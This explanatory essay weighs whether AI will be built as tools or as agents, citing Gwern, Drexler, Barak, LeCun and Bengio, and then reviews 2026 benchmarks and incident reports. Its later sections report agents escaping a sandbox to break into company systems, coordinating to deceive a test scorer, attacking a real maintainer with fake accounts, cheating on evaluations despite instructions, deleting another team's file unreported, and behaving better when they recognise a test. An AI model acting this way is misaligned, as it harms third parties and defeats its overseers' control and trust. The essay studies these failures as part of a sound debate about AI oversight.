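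Gwern concedes much of this, writing that legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together, as when someone hacks a fleet of drones, "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents. But Gwern concludes that the pressure to use agents will always be there, and that people will prefer them unless they are considerably worse than tools. This is a weaker claim than predicting that tools will vanish, and it leaves room for a law that requires human approval. Such a law would have to withstand a temptation to use agents that grows as models improve.

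### How acting could make a system more intelligent

Gwern's other argument is that a tool is less intelligent than an agent, as well as slower to use. Karnofsky's tool calculates the best action from a fixed data set, D. Gwern objects that such a system "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset". If its users don't like the answer, they can collect more data, but they will probably get more of what the system already has.

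The simplest example of the advantage is a search for a threshold. A program has to locate a hidden point, w, on a line from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. Every position below w has the label "no", and the rest have the label "yes".

- If the program learns from random positions, it has to wait until some of them happen to fall very close to w on both sides. This takes on the order of 1,000 labels.
- If it can choose the positions, it asks about 0.5 first. A "yes" means that w is no higher than 0.5, so it asks about 0.25 next. Each answer halves the remaining interval, and after 10 answers the interval is 1/1,024 long, just under 0.001.

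In general, reaching an error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε labels if the examples are picked at random, but only log(1/ε) if the program chooses which examples to have labeled. Gwern takes this result from Burr Settles's survey of active learning, the study of programs that choose their own training data.

Real problems rarely allow gains as large as those of the halving method, which requires every label to be right. A single wrong label sends the search into the wrong half, and the most informative questions tend to lie near the boundary, where labels are often least reliable. For statistical experiments that adapt their design to earlier results, Gwern cites gains nearer 50%.

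The case for acting is stronger when useful examples are too rare to find by chance. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a program could not learn gripping from it. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can make progress. Imitating experts avoids that problem, but experts don't make the worst mistakes, so they never show how to respond to them. Go programs trained only on human games could mishandle a "ladder", a chasing sequence that good players abandon early when it is bound to fail. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

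These examples show that choosing data helps, but Karnofsky's answer is that a tool can identify which data to collect and a person can collect it. A person could easily approve all ten questions in the threshold example, but not every attempt by a robot that needs a million of them. Much of the second argument therefore depends on the first, because a tool falls behind an agent when a person is too slow to collect its data.

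Gwern also counts as "actions" many things that leave a system a tool. The essay's list includes attention mechanisms, which give more weight to some parts of a network's input, and methods for deciding how long to compute or how fast to learn. A translation program that gives more weight to certain words still only displays a translation. Even a system that learns by acting can be used as a tool. AlphaGo learned by playing, but its owners could have it display a recommended move and leave a person to place the stone. Learning by acting may be the best way to make an intelligent system, but that is not a reason to let the system act in the world afterwards. Bengio's Scientist AI would forgo more of the benefit of learning by acting, because its training must never depend on the effects of its answers.

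### The superset proof

Gwern also offers a short general proof that an agent can always match a tool. Suppose V(π) measures how well a system does when it follows a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation. Let A be the set of policies open to an agent, and T the smaller set that only communicate. Every policy in T is also in A, since an agent can choose to do nothing except communicate. So

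max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T.

The agent behaves like the tool when actions don't help, and it can do better when they do. Gwern calls the proof trivial but says the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. Gwern also admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train, but expects them to perform better in the end.

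The proof concerns the best possible agent, which training may not find. A larger set of policies is harder to search, so a real agent can be worse than a real tool.

The argument also depends on what V measures. If V counts only speed and profit, an agent can score well while doing serious harm. If V also counts harm, the proof still holds, because the best agent would avoid causing it. But the same reasoning shows that the worst agent is at least as bad as the worst tool, and a buyer who can't tell good agents from bad ones in advance has to consider both.

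Most importantly, a tool is always used by a person, who can act on its advice and may know things the AI does not. An agent working alone therefore cannot necessarily match what the two do together. Letting the agent consult a person at any time would repair the proof in principle, but the agent would have to do so at the right times. It would not do so when it was confidently wrong, which is when human review is most valuable.

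### Drexler's case for specialised services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks competition will favour specialised AI systems over an all-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people value AI for services such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Developers can therefore combine specialised systems, including systems that develop new services. They can test each part separately, reuse the reliable ones and have rival systems criticise each other's proposals. He also argues that optimising a system for a bounded task constrains it more, because any computation spent on something else is wasted.

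The services in Drexler's report include agents with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars, although Gwern's reading list describes the report as a case for narrow tools winning economically. Drexler argues against the need for one general agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals in the world, so much of the report is compatible with Gwern's economic argument. Drexler agrees that the need for speed will put AI in direct control of missile guidance and financial trading.

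They differ over large decisions. Drexler expects leaders to keep making these themselves, because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can equally well suggest excellent options. People can also approve a fast response in advance. For example, the United States revised its nuclear strategy over decades, though the strategy provides for an almost immediate counterstrike. In the review calculation, L is enormous for such decisions and R is small by comparison.

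Drexler argues that even in fast-moving AI research, people can set the objectives and monitor the results without taking part in each step. Such monitoring could have helped Knight Capital. But a system monitored this way would not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it acts and people intervene only when something looks wrong.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, replied that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not divide neatly; to write the reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it, and could not see how separate services would share that work. Ngo also doubted that leaders would keep their role. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, a company has no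 reason to keep the executive and may give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

LLMs have since supported one of Ngo's points, because a single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler later accepted that this weakened the case for separate components, though not decisively, since developers still adapt general models to particular jobs. Ngo's point about the executive is less certain, because a board may keep an executive who adds nothing to the decisions so that it has a person to hold responsible, and the law may require one.

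### Barak's case for prediction

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that companies will build agents and that tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits, but he disputes the claim that intelligence comes from agency. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Barak (2023) compares a language model to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter. Similarly, a model that only predicts text can add intelligence to the person or AI agent using it.

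Barak's argument concerns the time and computation that training takes. Developers make a network more capable by adjusting it an enormous number of times, which they can do quickly when the data already contains the correct answer, the next word. In the discussion below the post, Barak wrote that nobody could take 3.6 trillion such steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that for an agent built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, 99.9% of the computation would go to prediction and the rest to the training and instructions that made it an agent.

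This is a good reply to the claim that a system must act to become intelligent. But a training stage's share of the computing doesn't measure how much it adds to the model's ability, and a small amount of further training can matter a great deal if it teaches the model to use what it knows. The figure also describes the models of 2023, and it falls as developers add more reinforcement learning. The data itself came from agents, because people ran the experiments, made the mistakes and wrote down what they learned, so a model trained on their records benefits from actions it did not have to take.

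When the essay first appeared, Gwern thought the idea that a tool might develop agent-like planning was mostly theoretical. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, changed that view because it could imitate agents even though its developers had trained it only to predict text. To predict what a person will write next, a model has to represent what that person is trying to do, and it can then continue the plan. Gwern later wrote that agency tends to emerge in any system of interesting intelligence, so engineers cannot assume it is absent just because they did not build it in.

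A model that writes a plan has not carried it out, and it may have no goal that lasts from one conversation to the next. Barak makes the same distinction when he says GPT is not an agent but can play one if asked. People are protected by this difference only while nobody connects the model to something that carries out its plans, such as Tallinn's master program.

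## Evidence on the three points in dispute

In 2023, some observers still called the leading language models non-agentic. Developers now routinely connect language models to software that carries out the models' plans. Newer evidence bears on whether people choose agents over tools, whether acting makes a system more intelligent, and whether an agent keeps to its goal.

### Whether people choose agents

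Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported figures on how much of its own work Claude does. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the share in its title from a securities filing, which also said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and said that people supervised this work.

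The 45-fold increase is better evidence that Anthropic uses agents than the 90% figure, because a tool could suggest nearly all the code while a person accepted each line. An engineer who approved every line would have to read about nine working weeks of 2024 output every day. Hardly anyone could do that carefully, so Claude probably does much of the work without a person approving each step. People presumably supervise it more as Drexler expected in AI research, by setting objectives and monitoring results.

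This fits Gwern's economic argument, but software is an easy case for agents because automated tests catch many errors with little effort and engineers can usually undo a bad change. The 26% estimate also comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. None of these figures measures how often people approve an agent's individual actions, or whether people would stop requiring approval where a mistake could kill someone.

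The savings from leaving people out can be large. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing machine-learning experiments. An average attempt cost $9,123 with an expert in charge and $282 with Claude Opus 5.5, counting salaries, computing and the use of AI models. The experts designed all the experiments, so a person who only approved the AI's choices would cost less. But even one hour of an expert's time, at $119, would add over 40% to the cost of the AI's attempt.

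### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

TasteVal consists of eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model taking the test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate AI model, the Coder, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

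Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure is a ratio:

M = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score.

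If the expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, M is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task gives almost the same result.

That result supports Gwern's economic argument, because a person who approves each experiment adds less when the AI chooses better than the person would. People could still contribute something. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

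Measuring how much an AI gains by acting requires testing the same model in both roles, rather than comparing an AI's choices with a person's. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 take the test in the usual way, giving instructions to the Coder, and then write and run the code itself. It scored 0.84 when it gave instructions and 0.80 when it did everything. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the data are also compatible with a sizeable advantage for either arrangement.

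This supports Karnofsky's answer that a system can decide which data to collect and leave the collecting to someone else. Here, though, that someone else was a fast AI model that did not wait for a person, so the two models together were still an agent. Putting a human in the Coder's place would bring back the delay that Gwern describes. Dividing the work also cost more, $190 per attempt compared with $101.

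Feedback appears to matter more than who runs the code. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the data behind them, so the models had to devise their own ways to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but both are in the direction Gwern would expect, since a system that sees the results of its attempts can correct them.

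A good enough predictor could skip some of those attempts. In another experiment, models received descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and predicted each score. A simple rule that repeats the last score had an average error of 0.608, while random variation between runs puts the lowest possible error at about 0.211. The best models closed half the gap between the two. This helps Barak's case that prediction supplies much of an AI's intelligence, because a model need not run an experiment whose result it can foresee. Where its predictions still fall short, the model has to run the experiment or have someone run it.

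More thinking may also reduce the number of experiments needed. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement. Gwern would count this extra reasoning as acting, but a tool could do it too.

TasteVal cannot settle the dispute about training. Barak argued that models get most of their ability from predicting data, while Gwern argued that systems learn better by trying things and seeing what happens. Opus 5.5 was trained in both ways, and TasteVal cannot separate their effects. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. More reinforcement learning might explain the change, but so might better prediction. A fair test would compare the same model before and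 after reinforcement learning, with equal amounts of computing.

The test also gives models the problem to solve and a clear score to improve. Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score AI safety proposals from 1 to 5, then used the scores to form 92 pairs in which the researchers largely agreed on the better proposal. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference in 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would match it in 77%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with the papers researchers in the same areas went on to write. The models could find a field's general directions but were worse at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers chose. This comparison partly tests conformity, because a proposal that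 differs from what people publish is not necessarily worse.

For now, these results support LeCun's picture of a scientist who picks the topic and an AI that works on it. They also suggest limits to what the models add once they have a topic. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI models' final solutions and found none with a component new to the literature, though they found none among the experts' solutions either.

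### Whether agents keep to the goal they have

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got around this restriction and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It said the agents' actions were unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

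METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there as they looked for ways to deceive the program that scored the test.

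The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident that month with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During a cybersecurity test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

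LeCun blamed the people who set up the tests. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, adding that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio blames the way companies train the models. He hypothesizes that models pick up goals from imitating people and from being rewarded for pleasing them, as LawZero also argues. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and use of software, and he suggests that the model afterwards acts as if the rewards were still coming. What earns reward can differ from what developers want, so the model may pursue something they never chose, including instrumental goals such as staying in operation. Bengio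 uses "seeks" reward as shorthand for this mechanism and makes no claim about consciousness.

LeCun and Bengio are partly describing different things. People gave the agents their final aim, which was to do well in the test. Attacking Hugging Face was an instrumental goal that nobody gave them, like disabling the human in Russell's example of the coffee robot. LeCun's "exactly" is therefore too strong, unless "asked to do" covers any means that would help. But the incident does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, which is the drive LeCun says AI will lack.

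Their explanations lead to different expectations. If the trouble came mainly from bad sandboxes and careless instructions, it should largely disappear once engineers fix both. If training by reward caused it, agents should sometimes break explicit rules to get a better result, in ordinary work as well as in hacking tests. Bengio also thinks the behaviour could become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers train them differently.

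The first explanation does not fit the UK test well, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, so there was no leak. LeCun could reply that giving a hacking agent internet access with its cyber safeguards off was also bad design.

The security company Dreadnode ran a more direct test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes giving 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no rule against cheating, 37.1% of the successful results involved it, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files. The researchers then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately, and finally listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more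 when instructed not to.

Clearer instructions prevented most of the cheating, as LeCun would expect, but in the remaining cases it is hard to say that the agents did exactly what people asked. Those cases fit Bengio's explanation better, although an agent can also break a rule by misunderstanding it. The exercises do not show that the models had acquired a new final goal, since the models were still trying to find the answers people had asked for.

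Careful design can reduce cheating further. An AI auditor checked every attempt in TasteVal and flagged no cheating in the final solutions of four leading models, including Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rates partly to prompts that discourage cheating and to an environment with few opportunities to cheat.

### What the cheating rates show

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The tracker counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, achieves the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. Faisal describes a case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report doing so.

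| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance. These companies all use broadly the same kind of training, so the details of how they do it probably matter a great deal. Anthropic's rate also fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, which looks like the gradual correction that LeCun compares to the development of the turbojet.

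Greater ability did not bring more cheating here. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and they are near the top of the table. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published by the UK institute in September, reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's model carried out forbidden attacks more often than its two predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute ran its tests entirely in simulation, with the model's cyber safeguards off. The two tests involve different versions and different temptations, so they do not show whether OpenAI solved the problem in between or whether the later model still behaves badly when it has a reason to hack.

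Low rates of misbehaviour in a test may also not carry over to real use, because a model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave differently outside one. When the UK institute repeated its Mythos 5 scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested.

Even a rate of 0.8% matters for a company that uses many agents. If the rate held for real tasks and each task were independent, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Most such cases would do little damage, but a company that no longer checks each action would need another way to find the serious ones.
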